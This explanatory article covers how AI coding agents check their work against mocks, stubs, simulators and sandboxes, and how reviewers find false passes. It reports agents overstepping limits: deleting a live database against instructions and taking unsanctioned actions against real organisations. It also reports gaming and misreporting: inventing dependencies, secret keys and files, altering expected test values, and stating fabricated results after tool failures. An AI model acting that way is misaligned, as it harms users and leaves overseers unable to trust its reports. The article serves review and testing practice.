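# AI agents that check their work against mocks and simulations instead of the real system

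## Self-checking by agents and the kinds of stand-in they use

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, run commands, edit code and call outside services until it has finished a task. Agents that write software usually run the program or a set of automated tests, read the output and fix what failed before they report back. Often, though, these tests use a simpler stand-in for a component that the finished program will depend on, such as a payment service, a database or a device.

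Human programmers have used such stand-ins for decades, mostly for good reasons. Agents add a difficulty because the same agent may write the program, write the stand-in, run the check and report the result. A single mistaken belief about the real component can then affect all four steps without being contradicted.

### From request to "done"

Suppose a small firm asks an agent, in a few sentences, to write an invoicing program. The program should take an unpaid invoice, charge the customer's card through a payment company's web interface, and record the charge in a database.

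A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and instructions and runs the commands it requests. OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes this process for the company's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness first puts the user's request into a prompt, together with instructions and a list of tools. The model then outputs either a request to run a tool, such as a shell command, or a message for the user. If it outputs a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds. It ends when the model outputs a message with no further tool request, and the harness returns control to the user.

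For the invoicing program, the agent might read the firm's existing code and database layout, write one function that charges a card and another that stores the charge, and then write tests for both. One test fails because a column name is misspelt. The agent corrects the name, reruns the tests and, when they all pass, reports that the program is finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding agent, divides such a run into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, the agent is asked to fix failing tests and also finishes by rerunning them.

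Self-verification means the checks that an agent runs on its own work before it declares the task finished. The basic loop sets no standard for these checks. In Bolin's account, the closing message returns control to the user whether the agent tested the program thoroughly, badly or not at all. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that an ordinary run stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Claude gives the user "something it believes works".

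Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a distinction that shows how far that belief can be from the facts. The transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, and the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. For the invoicing program, the outcome is a charge of the right amount on the customer's card and a matching row in the firm's records. "All tests pass" is a line in the transcript, and its strength as evidence about the outcome depends on what answered the program's calls during the tests.

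An engineer at Anthropic who had agents build whole applications found that they tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. One agent, working alone on Claude Opus 4.5, produced a game-making tool whose games did not respond to the player's input, and nothing on the screen showed why. To fix this, the engineer added a separate agent that clicked through the running application and inspected its database. A separate program or person that checks an agent's work is called a verifier.

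### Five kinds of test double

Testing the function that charges the card against the live payment service would take real money from a real card, so the agent writes a replacement for the service. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, named such replacements test doubles, after film stunt doubles. A double has to offer only the calls that the test needs, and it need not behave exactly like the original. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, describes each of Meszaros's five kinds in a line, and all five have an obvious version for the payment service.

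| Kind | What it does | A version for the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a place in a list of arguments; the code never uses it | An empty "payment client" passed to a function that only formats the invoice |
| Stub | Gives canned answers | A function that answers every charge request with "succeeded" |
| Spy | Gives canned answers and records the calls it receives | The same function, plus a list of every amount and card for the test to inspect later |
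| Mock | Carries advance expectations about the calls, and fails the test if the calls differ | An object that expects exactly one charge, of 12.50 dollars, to one card |
| Fake | Really works, but by a shortcut that makes it unfit for production | A small in-memory ledger that adds up charges and subtracts refunds |

Meszaros says a dummy "isn't really a Test Double per se", since nothing calls it. He also divides stubs into responders, which return valid values, and saboteurs, which return errors. A saboteur that returns "card declined" makes it easy to check whether the invoicing program wrongly marks the invoice as paid.

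Spies and mocks are easy to confuse because both observe the calls the code makes to other components. A spy records the calls, and the test checks them afterwards. A mock checks each call as it arrives and fails the test at the first wrong argument, and a final step catches expected calls that were never made. Meszaros points out that whoever writes the mock must therefore be able to predict most or all of the arguments before the code runs. This requirement is especially important when the same agent writes both the code and the predictions.

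The test gives a fake no such instructions. Meszaros describes a project that replaced its database with in-memory tables, after which its tests ran 50 times faster.

Other writers use these terms more loosely than these two authors do. *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, a cross-reference of the same patterns, lists writers who call a stub a fake, a dummy or a mock. Many programmers say "mock" for all five kinds of stand-in, and Python's standard `Mock` class records calls for later inspection, which makes it a spy in Meszaros's terms. So when an agent reports that it "mocked the payment API", the reader can't tell what the replacement did. Agents also build stand-ins outside the tests. If the payment company's software package will not install, for example, an agent may write its own package under the same name, which is a fabricated dependency.

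### Checking the result and checking the calls

Fowler also distinguishes two ways a test can judge code, using the example of a warehouse that holds 50 bottles of a whisky and an order for all 50. In state verification, the test fills the order from a real warehouse object, then checks that the order counts as filled and that no bottles remain. In behavior verification, the test uses a mock warehouse and checks that the order called the method for checking stock and then the method for removing it, each with the right product and quantity. Mocks always use behavior verification, while the other doubles usually use state verification.

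Checking state is a strong test with a real warehouse object, but it can be very weak with a stand-in. In another of Fowler's examples, a stub mail service counts the messages it receives, and he concedes that a test for a count of one doesn't check the recipient or the contents.

In the invoicing program, a check on state might read the firm's database and find the invoice marked as paid, 12.50 dollars, but the program wrote that row itself because a stub returned a canned "succeeded". A check on calls might confirm that the program requested one charge of 12.50 dollars, though the agent supplied both the amount requested and the amount the test expects. Neither test reads the payment company's own record, which determines whether the firm gets its money.

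A test can read that record. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes a benchmark from the payment company Stripe. In its 11 coding environments, agents build or repair payment software much like the invoicing program, using keys to Stripe's test mode. For some tasks, the automatic grader looks up the payment objects that the run created at Stripe, so a row in the agent's own database would not be enough to pass.

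### Simulators, sandboxes, staging and live systems

Test doubles are usually part of the test code, while larger stand-ins run separately. A simulator is a separate program that imitates the real component from the outside. For example, an invoicing program can connect to a simulator over the network as it would to the payment company. The simulator keeps track of earlier requests, so a refund succeeds only after a charge. There is no sharp distinction between a simulator and an elaborate fake. Whoever builds the simulator decides what it rejects, and one that an agent builds from memory will contain the agent's errors about the original.

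A payment company's sandbox differs from a mock written by the agent because the company itself runs it. The sandbox moves no money, but it does check requests. Stripe's *Error handling* recommends sending a charge without a currency in a sandbox to trigger the error. The same page uses a test card that always succeeds, unlike real customers' cards. According to Stripe's *Error codes*, keys and objects from test mode do not work in live mode, and vice versa. A sandbox is therefore still a stand-in, though a far more informative one than anything the agent could write.

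"Sandbox" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In Bolin's description of Codex, the sandbox limits which files the agent may write and whether it may use the network. An agent in this kind of sandbox with the network switched off cannot reach the payment company's sandbox.

A staging system is a complete copy of the firm's product, with its own database and no customers, running on the same kind of servers as the live product. It allows a realistic test of the firm's own software, but payments normally still go through a sandbox. The program charges customers' actual cards only in the live system, where a mistake costs somebody money.

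### What a passing test establishes

A test that passes with a stand-in shows that the program gave the right result on the inputs tried, given the stand-in's answers to its requests. If the real component would answer those requests in the same way, the program will also work with it on those inputs. Otherwise, the test doesn't show whether it will. The test can't check whether the answers would match, because it doesn't use the real component. Meszaros warns that a test with a stand-in runs the code in a different configuration from production, so at least one test should run without the stand-in.

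In the invoicing program, one reasonable but mistaken assumption is enough to make the premise fail. A customer owes 12.50 dollars. The agent assumes that the payment interface takes amounts in dollars and writes a function that sends 12.50. It then writes a mock that expects 12.50 and returns "succeeded". The amounts match, so the program marks the invoice as paid, the test passes and the agent reports success.

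The real interface requires 1250 for a charge of $12.50, because Stripe's *Supported currencies* requires every amount in the currency's minor unit, which for dollars is cents. An amount of 12.50 is not a whole number of cents, and Stripe lists the error code `parameter_invalid_integer` for this case. The program passed its test but cannot charge this customer, so the test result was a false pass, meaning a check that passes although the work fails against the real component.

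Human programmers make the same mistake. A bug report for CiviCRM, software that charities use, is titled *Cannot process a amount with a decimal value like £1.13* and quotes Stripe's reply, "Invalid integer: 1.13". Payments in whole pounds went through without an error.

The error is harder to notice when Stripe accepts the charge. Suppose the invoice is for 50 dollars and the program sends the integer 50, which Stripe takes as an amount in cents. Stripe's minimum charge in dollars is 50 cents, so the request is valid under its published rules and the customer pays 50 cents. The interface returns no error, and the firm's database shows 50 dollars received. Every whole-dollar invoice of 50 dollars or more would be charged at a hundredth of its price until someone compared the books with the bank account.

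An agent also can't fix this with general knowledge of how payments work, because the correct number depends on the company, the interface and the currency. At Stripe, multiplying an amount by 100 is right for dollars but wrong for yen, which has no smaller unit there, so a 500-yen invoice would become a charge of 50,000 yen. Adyen, another payment company, also uses minor units except in its Terminal API, according to its *Currency codes*. Its list includes currencies with three decimals, so 10 Bahraini dinars becomes 10000.

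Code that correctly multiplies dollars by 100 to get cents can still produce an invalid amount. In January 2026, RGJ (2026), a user of the forum software Discourse, reported that its subscription add-on could not set a price of 19.99 dollars. The code multiplied by 100, but in the binary arithmetic that computers use for fractions, the result was 1998.9999999999998, which Stripe rejected as an invalid integer. On February 20, developers merged a fix that rounds the result. A mock whose expected amount came from the same multiplication would have matched the faulty value. The price of 12.50 converts to exactly 1250, so a test with that one invoice would have passed even against Stripe. Testing with the real component removes the need to assume that a stand-in behaves the same way, but the result still covers only the inputs tried.

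Test inputs can be stand-ins even when an agent's requests reach the real system. In one group of Liang and Ho's tasks, agents had to upgrade Stripe's software library across a breaking change without altering what the program did. Some agents tested the result with customer IDs that did not exist, received status 400 (which Stripe's *Errors* lists as an unacceptable request) and took the error as a sign that the program was working. An error about a missing customer is almost no evidence of how the upgraded program handles an existing one. In a more successful run, the agent first wrote scripts to create test data, then called the upgraded program with that data. The benchmark's models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now well behind the best available, so these runs give little evidence of how often current agents test with invented customers.

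## Deciding which checks need the real component

An agent that ran every check against the real payment service, database and mail system would seldom report a false pass, but it would work slowly, run up fees and sometimes do irreversible damage. Programmers have argued since the early 2000s about how much testing should use real components, and most of their arguments also apply to agents.

### What test doubles make possible

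Test doubles are faster than real components, which matters when there are many tests. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter in Google's guide to software engineering, describes a function that sends a request to an outside server and stores the response in a database. Running a handful of tests with the real server is manageable, but running thousands could take hours. The chapter sets no fixed limit, since an extra second per test may be reasonable for five tests but not for 500. An agent reruns its tests after most edits, and at that rate 500 tests would add more than eight minutes to each round. Google encourages a mix of about 80% unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 20% broader tests, according to Abseil, the site that publishes the guide.

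Doubles also give the same answer every time. A test that uses a real server can fail because the server is overloaded or its contents have changed, even though nobody has touched the program. Trenk and Bly warn that developers who see many such failures start to ignore them. An agent may make the worse mistake of changing code that was correct.

Some errors are almost impossible to trigger on request. For example, the payment company might charge the card, but the connection might break before its answer reaches the invoicing program. The firm can't ask the company to stage this, but a stub can imitate the broken connection on every run, and the test can check whether the program charges the customer again. *Mock types that you want* (felipefzdz, 2015) quotes an advocate of mocks who makes the same exception for outside libraries, saying that mocks help with testing failures that are hard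 to trigger and with checking that a program cancels a half-finished transaction.

Finally, a double has no effect on the outside world, so a test suite can use one to avoid emailing customers or paying a card fee on each run.

The programmers who developed mocks also intended them as a way to design software. In the "mockist" style that Fowler describes, a programmer starts at the outer edge of a program and mocks the parts behind it. Each expectation on a mock then specifies what the next part has to do. Mockist tests also help locate faults, because a bug usually breaks only the tests of the code that contains it. In the abstract of a 2004 paper, reproduced in jMock's *Articles and Papers*, four of these developers call mocks "less interesting as a technique for isolating tests from third-party libraries" than people think. One of the four, Steve Freeman, advised programmers to "only mock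 what you own", as gojko (2009) reports.

### The case for real components

"Classical" testers use real objects wherever they can and a double where the real object is awkward to use. In Fowler's whisky example, a classical tester uses the real warehouse object and replaces only the mail service, while a mockist replaces both.

Google adopted the classical view after trying the alternative. Trenk and Bly recount that mocking frameworks, which are libraries that create doubles in a line or two, at first seemed to suit every problem. After several years and many tests, engineers found that these tests needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs. The chapter recommends the real implementation whenever it is fast, gives repeatable results and has simple dependencies. Its second choice is a fake that the real component's owners maintain and test against the original, followed by stubs and mocks.

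The main reason for this order is that a stub copies part of the component's contract (the rules about which requests it accepts and what it returns), and nothing guarantees that the copy is right. Yu (2018), in *Testing on the Toilet*, a Google series of short testing lessons, describes a program that uploads a file to a cloud service. The test uses a mock and labels the file "plain/text", and it passes even if the real service does not recognize that label. Yu's better version uploads the file to the service, fetches it back and compares the contents. When only mocks are available, Yu tells programmers to add tests of the whole system or check by hand.

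The two schools disagree mostly about a program's own internal parts. Classical testers object that mocks tie a test to the calls the code makes internally, so a harmless rewrite breaks the test. Mockists answer that thinking about those calls in advance improves the design. They also complain that one bug can cause failures throughout a classical test suite, and classical testers reply that whoever made the last edit can usually find the cause quickly. Fowler prefers the classical style but admits he has tried the mockist style only on toy programs. In a later public discussion, Fowler, Kent Beck and David Heinemeier Hansson all claimed to "mock almost nothing", according to Thoughtworks' *Mockists Are Dead. Long Live Classicists*.

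The schools disagree much less about the payment company. Both would use a test double in the quick tests, and Fowler insists that either school also needs broader tests across the whole system. An agent that mocks the payment interface and reports success without those broader tests has therefore followed neither school.

A common compromise is to put all calls to an outside service into one small class, called a wrapper, and mock the wrapper. Trenk and Kennedy (2020), in *Testing on the Toilet*, recommend this when no real implementation or fake is usable. A reader replied by asking how to test the wrapper itself. The question matters for the invoicing program because the wrapper is probably where dollars are converted to cents, so mocking it would remove the faulty line from the test. A wrapper reduces the amount of code that needs a live check, but the wrapper itself still needs one.

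Maintaining mocks is less of a concern when an agent can rewrite a hundred of them in a minute. But the same model often writes both the program and its mocks, which strengthens the objection about contracts.

### What live checks can cost

Live checks take preparation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses tests of complete systems that contain agents. These tests usually need a deployed or nearly deployed system, realistic inputs and some way to inspect the resulting files, database entries and outside calls. Much of this also applies to testing software that agents write. But the biggest drawback of live checks is the harm an agent can do with access to a live system, and two incidents show how that harm can arise.

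In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze on all changes and against explicit instructions. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, adds that the agent fabricated data.

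According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, Replit applications at the time used a single database for both testing and live customer data. Replit then separated the two. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most applications it can read a nearly up-to-date copy. Users can also test changes on a temporary copy of the production system before customers see them.

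The second incident came from a test of hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it stopped all the runs, shut off internal access to its most capable models and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the figures don't indicate how often an ordinary coding agent would act this way. Open internet access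 is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

An agent can also be wrong about whether a system is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The people running the tests had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

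An instruction such as "this is only a test" or "do not touch production" is therefore weak protection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. For the invoicing firm, the simplest precaution is to give the agent a test-mode payment key, but not the live key or the production database password.

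### Five questions for each component

The choice is between a test double, a real local copy, a test account and a supervised live check. Five questions are usually enough to decide, and a component may need more than one kind of check.

1. Who controls the interface? If the firm wrote the component or can run it on its own machines, the agent should test with a real local copy. It then needs doubles only for faults that the copy won't produce on demand.
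2. Which claim must the check support? "The invoice stays unpaid when the card is declined" is mainly about the firm's program, and a double can support it. "The payment company accepts this request and charges 12.50 dollars" is about the company's system, so the check has to reach something that the company runs.
3. Can someone undo the action? If not, the agent should not take it alone, however little it costs.
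4. What does a call cost, in fees, waiting time and usage limits? The answer mostly determines how often to run the check. A free call that takes a fraction of a second can follow every edit, while an expensive one may have to wait until just before release.
5. Does a test account exist? If so, the agent can use it freely for claims about an outside company. A supervised live check is necessary if there is no such account, or if the account differs from the live service on the point in question.

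In a supervised live check, a person approves the exact action beforehand, holds the credentials and looks at the result. The action should be as small as possible and affect only things that belong to the firm, such as its card or mailbox. If even a supervised check is impossible, the agent's report should list the claim as untested.

Calls that only read information need less supervision than calls that change something. A read-only key lets an agent check its assumptions against live records without being able to delete those records. The agent can still see private data, so the firm may want to limit which records it can read.

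### The invoicing program, part by part

The answers differ for the four main parts of the invoicing program.

| Question | Tax calculation | Database | Payment interface | Email sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The firm | The firm, which can run a copy | The payment company | A mail provider |
| What is the claim? | The tax is right to the cent | The program stores each payment once | The customer pays the right amount | The right customer gets the right invoice |
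| Can someone undo it? | Nothing to undo | Yes, in a local copy | Partly, with a refund | No |
| What does a call cost? | Nothing | Almost nothing | A fee and real money | Almost nothing |
| Is there a test account? | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Perhaps; the firm's own mailbox will do |
| Which check? | The real function | A real local copy | Test account, then one supervised live charge | Test double, then a supervised live message |

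The tax calculation is ordinary code that runs in far less than a millisecond, so replacing it with a mock saves no time. The difficulty is finding the correct amounts to compare its results with. Suppose an invoice has three items at 1.12 dollars each and the tax rate is 20%. Rounding the tax on each item gives 22 cents three times, or 66 cents, but rounding once on the total gives 67. If the agent uses the same method in the program and to work out the expected answer, the test will pass even if the law requires the other method. The expected amounts should come from the tax authority's worked examples or from old invoices that an accountant has checked. If the program gets its tax rates from an outside service, the agent should answer the five questions separately for that service.

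For the database, the agent can run the same version of the same database software on its own machine and load the firm's table layout. A mock is a poor substitute. Needham (2009), in *TDD*, criticizes tests that mock Hibernate, a Java library for storing data, because the people writing them are guessing which calls are correct. rednafi, in *Test state, not interactions*, shows a mock-based test that passes where a real database would report a broken rule. In the invoicing program, the rule might be that no two payments can have the same reference number. A local copy of the database enforces this automatically, whereas a fake enforces it only if someone wrote the rule into it. An empty copy contains none of the firm's odd old records, so before changing the table layout, the agent should also test on a copy of the production data with customers' details removed.

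The payment interface needs three kinds of check. Doubles cover the program's own reactions, such as what it does after a broken connection. Tests in the test account cover whether the payment company would treat a second request as a repeat or as a new charge, because that depends on the company. These tests must also read the charge back from the company's records to catch an amount that is valid but wrong, such as 50 cents for a 50-dollar invoice. A person should then use the live system to charge the firm's own card, compare the record and refund the money. This can catch mistakes that the test account can't reveal, such as a test-mode key left in the live settings.

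Email is the clearest case for a test double. Khorikov's *Mocking best practices* recommends mocking only dependencies whose traffic other applications can observe. Outgoing mail fits that rule, but a database that only the invoicing program uses does not. The double should be a spy that keeps each whole message, so that the test can check the number of messages and each one's address, amount and attached invoice. A spy can't show whether the mail provider will accept the message or whether it will land in a spam folder. To test that, a person can approve sending one live message to a mailbox the firm owns. During testing, the mail account should be unable to send to any other address, because a faulty loop could email every customer within seconds, and the firm couldn't recall the messages.

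## Finding stand-ins in an agent's work, and how common they are

When an agent reports that the invoicing program is finished and every test passes, a reviewer can use three other records to find out which tests reached the payment company. The diff lists the lines the agent added and removed. The command log holds every command it ran, with the output. The payment company keeps its own record of the requests it receives, and the agent normally can't edit that record.

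### Six forms and their signs

| Form | Example in the invoicing program | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mocked dependency | A unit test replaces the payment client | `Mock`, `patch`, `stub` or `fake` in a test file |
| Mock of the thing under test | A test of the charging function replaces the charging function | The test replaces the function that its own name refers to |
| Catch-all stub | A payment client answers every call with success | A bare `MagicMock()`, or a small server with one reply for every request |
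| Fabricated dependency | The agent writes a package under the payment company's name | A failed install in the log, then a new module with the same name |
| Silent sample data | The program assumes a 20% tax rate when the rate service is down | An error handler outside the test files that returns fixed values |
| Invented file | The agent writes a table of tax rates and saves it as the tax authority's | A failed download in the log, then a command that contains the file's whole text |

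Mocking a dependency is often good practice. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoicing program. A payment service should try again after a timeout and stop once the bank has authorized the payment, but a faulty version requests a second authorization. Both versions return "true", so both pass a check on the result. A mock that expects exactly two calls fails the faulty version, which makes three. With a mock like this, the reviewer only has to ask whether some other check reaches the bank.

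A mock of the thing under test has no such use. A test might replace `charge_invoice` with a function that returns "paid", call `charge_invoice`, and check that the answer is "paid". It would pass even if the agent had left the original function empty. The problem is harder to see when the test replaces only a helper containing the important logic, such as the conversion from dollars to cents. A reviewer can check by putting a deliberate error in the first line of the original function or helper and rerunning the test. If the test still passes, it almost certainly never ran that line.

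Catch-all stubs hide a different mistake, which is calling methods that don't exist. Python's `MagicMock` accepts any method name with any arguments and returns another `MagicMock`, which counts as true in an `if` statement. If the program misspells a method as `client.crate_charge` and then marks the invoice as paid when `response.succeeded` is true, a test that uses a bare `MagicMock` as the client still passes. A mock built from the real library with `create_autospec` rejects method names that the library lacks. It would still accept 12.50 where the payment company requires 1250, because it copies the library's method names and argument lists but not the company's rules.

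The clearest sign of a fabricated dependency is the order of events in the log. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that agents that could not obtain a required package usually tried a normal install first and then wrote a local stub. The reviewer can check which file Python loaded the package from, or install the program on a clean machine that has none of the agent's files. If the package existed only on the agent's machine, the installation or the first run will fail.

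Sample data or a default value that a program uses silently can do more damage than a bad test, because it is in the code that customers use. For example, if a tax-rate service fails and the program assumes 20% without reporting it, every invoice looks normal but some are wrong. An agent may have added the default so that a demonstration would run. A fallback is acceptable if the firm asked for it and the program reports each use. Reviewers can search outside the test files for the words "sample", "demo", "default" and "placeholder", and for error handlers that catch every kind of error.

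An invented file can look exactly like a downloaded one in the project folder. A reviewer can tell them apart by checking the log for either a download command or a step where the model wrote the file's contents itself. If the log is missing, the reviewer can download the original from its publisher and compare it with the file in the folder.

### Searching the diff and the log

A plain text search of the diff finds most test doubles with conventional names. A reviewer can search for the same terms that Hora and Robbes (2026) used in their automated search of code for *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*: names containing "dummy", "stub", "mock", "spy" or "fake", plus "monkeypatch" and the standard ways of using Python's `patch`.

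The list misses doubles with ordinary names, such as a second class called `PaymentClient` in the test folder, and simulators that run as separate programs. The reviewer should therefore look for new folders named after an outside package, changes to the list of packages the project installs, and settings that point the program at `localhost`, the agent's own machine. The reviewer should also check whether expected values in old tests have changed. In one of Matter's runs, the agent invented a secret key and then changed the test's expected signature to match it.

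The diff covers only the files that the project tracks. An agent can install a package it wrote in Python's system folders, outside the diff, so the reviewer also needs the log. Logs can run to hundreds of steps, but searching for failed commands shortens the review. After each failed install, download or connection, the reviewer reads the next few steps to see whether the agent solved the problem, reported it or wrote a replacement.

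This search misses failures that produce no error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. When a tool refused permission, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. When a tool returned only part of the data without signalling a problem, 38.3% did. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

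*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast, mainly with gemini-2.5-flash. Given instructions like those in deployed products, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok" but the tool had blacked out the requested value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining.

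Both experiments measured answers, so they don't show how often agents invent packages or files, but they give a reviewer a reason to check successful commands too. If the firm has 4,000 invoices and the log records a query that returned 1,000 rows, the agent may have built and tested the program on a quarter of the data.

### Counting requests and the switch-off test

Reading an agent's work can show that a stand-in exists, but it is a slow way to prove that a test reached the real component. Counting the requests the component receives is more direct. For a payment service, the reviewer can create a test-mode key that nothing else uses, run the tests with it, and then check the payment company's request log. For a local database, the reviewer can log every query. If the component keeps no log, the reviewer can count requests with a proxy, a program that passes network traffic along and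 records it.

If three tests are supposed to create charges, at least three charge requests should arrive. The total number of requests can mislead, since a program may contact the company once at start-up to check its key. The reviewer should look at which operations were requested and whether they succeeded. In Liang and Ho's benchmark, the agents that tested with invented customer IDs did send requests to Stripe, but Stripe rejected them.

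The reviewer then switches the component off and runs the same tests again. For the payment company, this means blocking the test machine's connection to the company's address. For a local database, it means stopping the database program. The live system stays on throughout. The agent should take no part in the rerun, because it may write a stand-in to get around a connection error.

A test that still passes when the component is blocked did not need a response from it. Suppose the invoicing program has 40 tests and all of them pass with the payment company blocked. If the request log was also empty after the first run, the tests never contacted the company, and the passes are no evidence that it will accept a charge. Suppose the agent then adds six tests that use the test account. In the next run with the company blocked, those six should fail and the other 40 should pass.

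Together, the two checks distinguish cases that either one alone would confuse.

| Requests arrived with the component on? | Tests pass with it off? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Stand-ins or stored replies answered every call |
| Yes | Yes | The program called the component, but the tests would accept any answer or none; look for silent sample data |
| Yes | No | At least some tests depend on the component |
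| No | No | The reviewer counted in the wrong place, or the block also cut off something else |

Several things can make the result misleading. Some test suites skip a test when they can't reach a service, and a hurried reader may take "40 passed, 6 skipped" for success. Others record the component's real replies once and replay them later, so they pass with the component off. Tests of how the program handles a broken connection should also pass with the component off. The reviewer should switch the component back on and run the tests again to confirm that the failures came from switching it off.

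A failure in the switch-off run shows only that the test needs some kind of reply. A test that only checks whether the payment company replied would also fail, but it wouldn't catch a charge for a hundredth of the right amount.

### How often agents add mocks

The largest count of mocks in agents' work comes from Hora and Robbes. They began with 114,098 active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept those that were written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and had settings files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. This left 2,168 projects, which received 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025.

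Coding agents often sign their commits as author or co-author, and Hora and Robbes used these signatures to identify 48,563 agent commits. They checked 500 by hand, and all were correctly identified. They then selected the commits that added or changed test files, and searched for names of test doubles that appeared in the added lines but not in the deleted ones. This excludes commits that only moved an old mock. Of 100 flagged commits checked by hand, 94 contained test doubles.

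| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that add or change tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
| Test commits that add mocks | 3,934 (36%) | 40,966 (26%) |

Here "mocks" means all five kinds of test double. Agents also changed tests more often, so the gap is wider across all commits. About 8% of agent commits added a mock, compared with 3% of other commits. Agents made 9% of all commits that added mocks, and 19% of those in repositories created in 2025.

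The comparison between 36% and 26% mixes projects that use agents heavily with projects that hardly use them, and some kinds of software need more mocks than others. Hora and Robbes therefore also compared agents with other contributors inside the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.252, which Hora and Robbes class as small. A delta of 0 means that the two groups' shares overlap completely, and 1 means that every agent share is higher than every share for other contributors. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% and 24%, and the effect size was practically zero (0.002). The median repository in that group had only five agent test commits, so the group's percentages are rough.

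Pooled figures can also hide a difference. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 sets of proposed changes that developers had accepted into 391 Java repositories. Overall, 60.1% of contributions with agents changed test code, as did 59.4% of those without. Among contributions of the same size in the same repository, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher for those with agents.

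Milanese and colleagues also found that agents' contributions add new tests more often and modify old ones less often. A new test is more likely than an edited one to introduce a new mock, so part of the gap that Hora and Robbes measured may come from the kind of work agents do rather than a preference for mocks. Hora and Robbes did not adjust for the size of each commit either, and some of the "other" commits probably contain unlabelled agent work.

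They also found that, of the 496 repositories where agents added any test double, 95% had at least one agent commit with "mock" in a double's name. This does not mean that 95% of the doubles agents write are mocks in the strict sense. The share of repositories was 33% for "spy" and 32% for "fake". For other contributors in these repositories, the figures were 91% for "mock", 51% for "spy" and 57% for "fake".

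Hora and Robbes conclude that agents use a narrower range of doubles than other contributors do. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the other contributors usually made many more commits per repository and so had more chances to use each type's name at least once. The names also don't reliably identify the type of double, since many programmers call every type a mock.

### Whether the mocks are wrong

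A count of mocks does not show how many were mistakes. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, had one of the highest counts in the study, with mocks added in 61 of the 87 agent commits that touched its tests. But its instructions for agents tell them to mock outside services, so the agents were doing as they were told. The browser-use project's instructions tell agents never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits in that project that added mocks, and two of them seemed to break the rule. The count also doesn't distinguish a sensible mock of the payment company from a mock of the thing under test, since both contain the same words.

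Ning and colleagues looked more closely at what agents put into their test doubles. They took 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects and removed the mocks, stubs and mock assertions (checks on how the mocks were called). They also removed the code of the real dependencies, to imitate a component that the agent can't reach. Three coding agents, all running DeepSeek-v4-pro, then had five minutes per set to write new mocks, stubs and assertions.

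When an agent finished in time, over 99% of its tests passed in Java and all of them passed in Python. To see whether the doubles behaved as intended, Ning and colleagues compared them with reference versions that developers had written and checked. In Python, about 54% of the agents' stubs matched a reference stub in every respect, including the method, the arguments and the return value. The figure for mock assertions was 48%. In Java, the figures were 71% for stubs and 76% for mock assertions.

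A mismatch is not always an error, because two programmers can write different stubs that are equally good. The reference was also another double, not the live component, so the study can't show how many of these tests would give a false pass. But the near-perfect pass rate did not indicate whether the doubles matched. Reviewers therefore need to check the values a stub returns against the component's documentation or, better, against a reply from the component itself.

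### How often agents invent files

Invented files are much harder to count in public code, because the evidence is in command logs that few projects publish. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied them in an experiment. "Upward deception" is a term from research on organizations for a subordinate hiding a failure from a superior. The researchers wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and ran them with agents built on 11 models. The instructions never asked for deception, but a missing tool or file made most of the tasks impossible to complete honestly.

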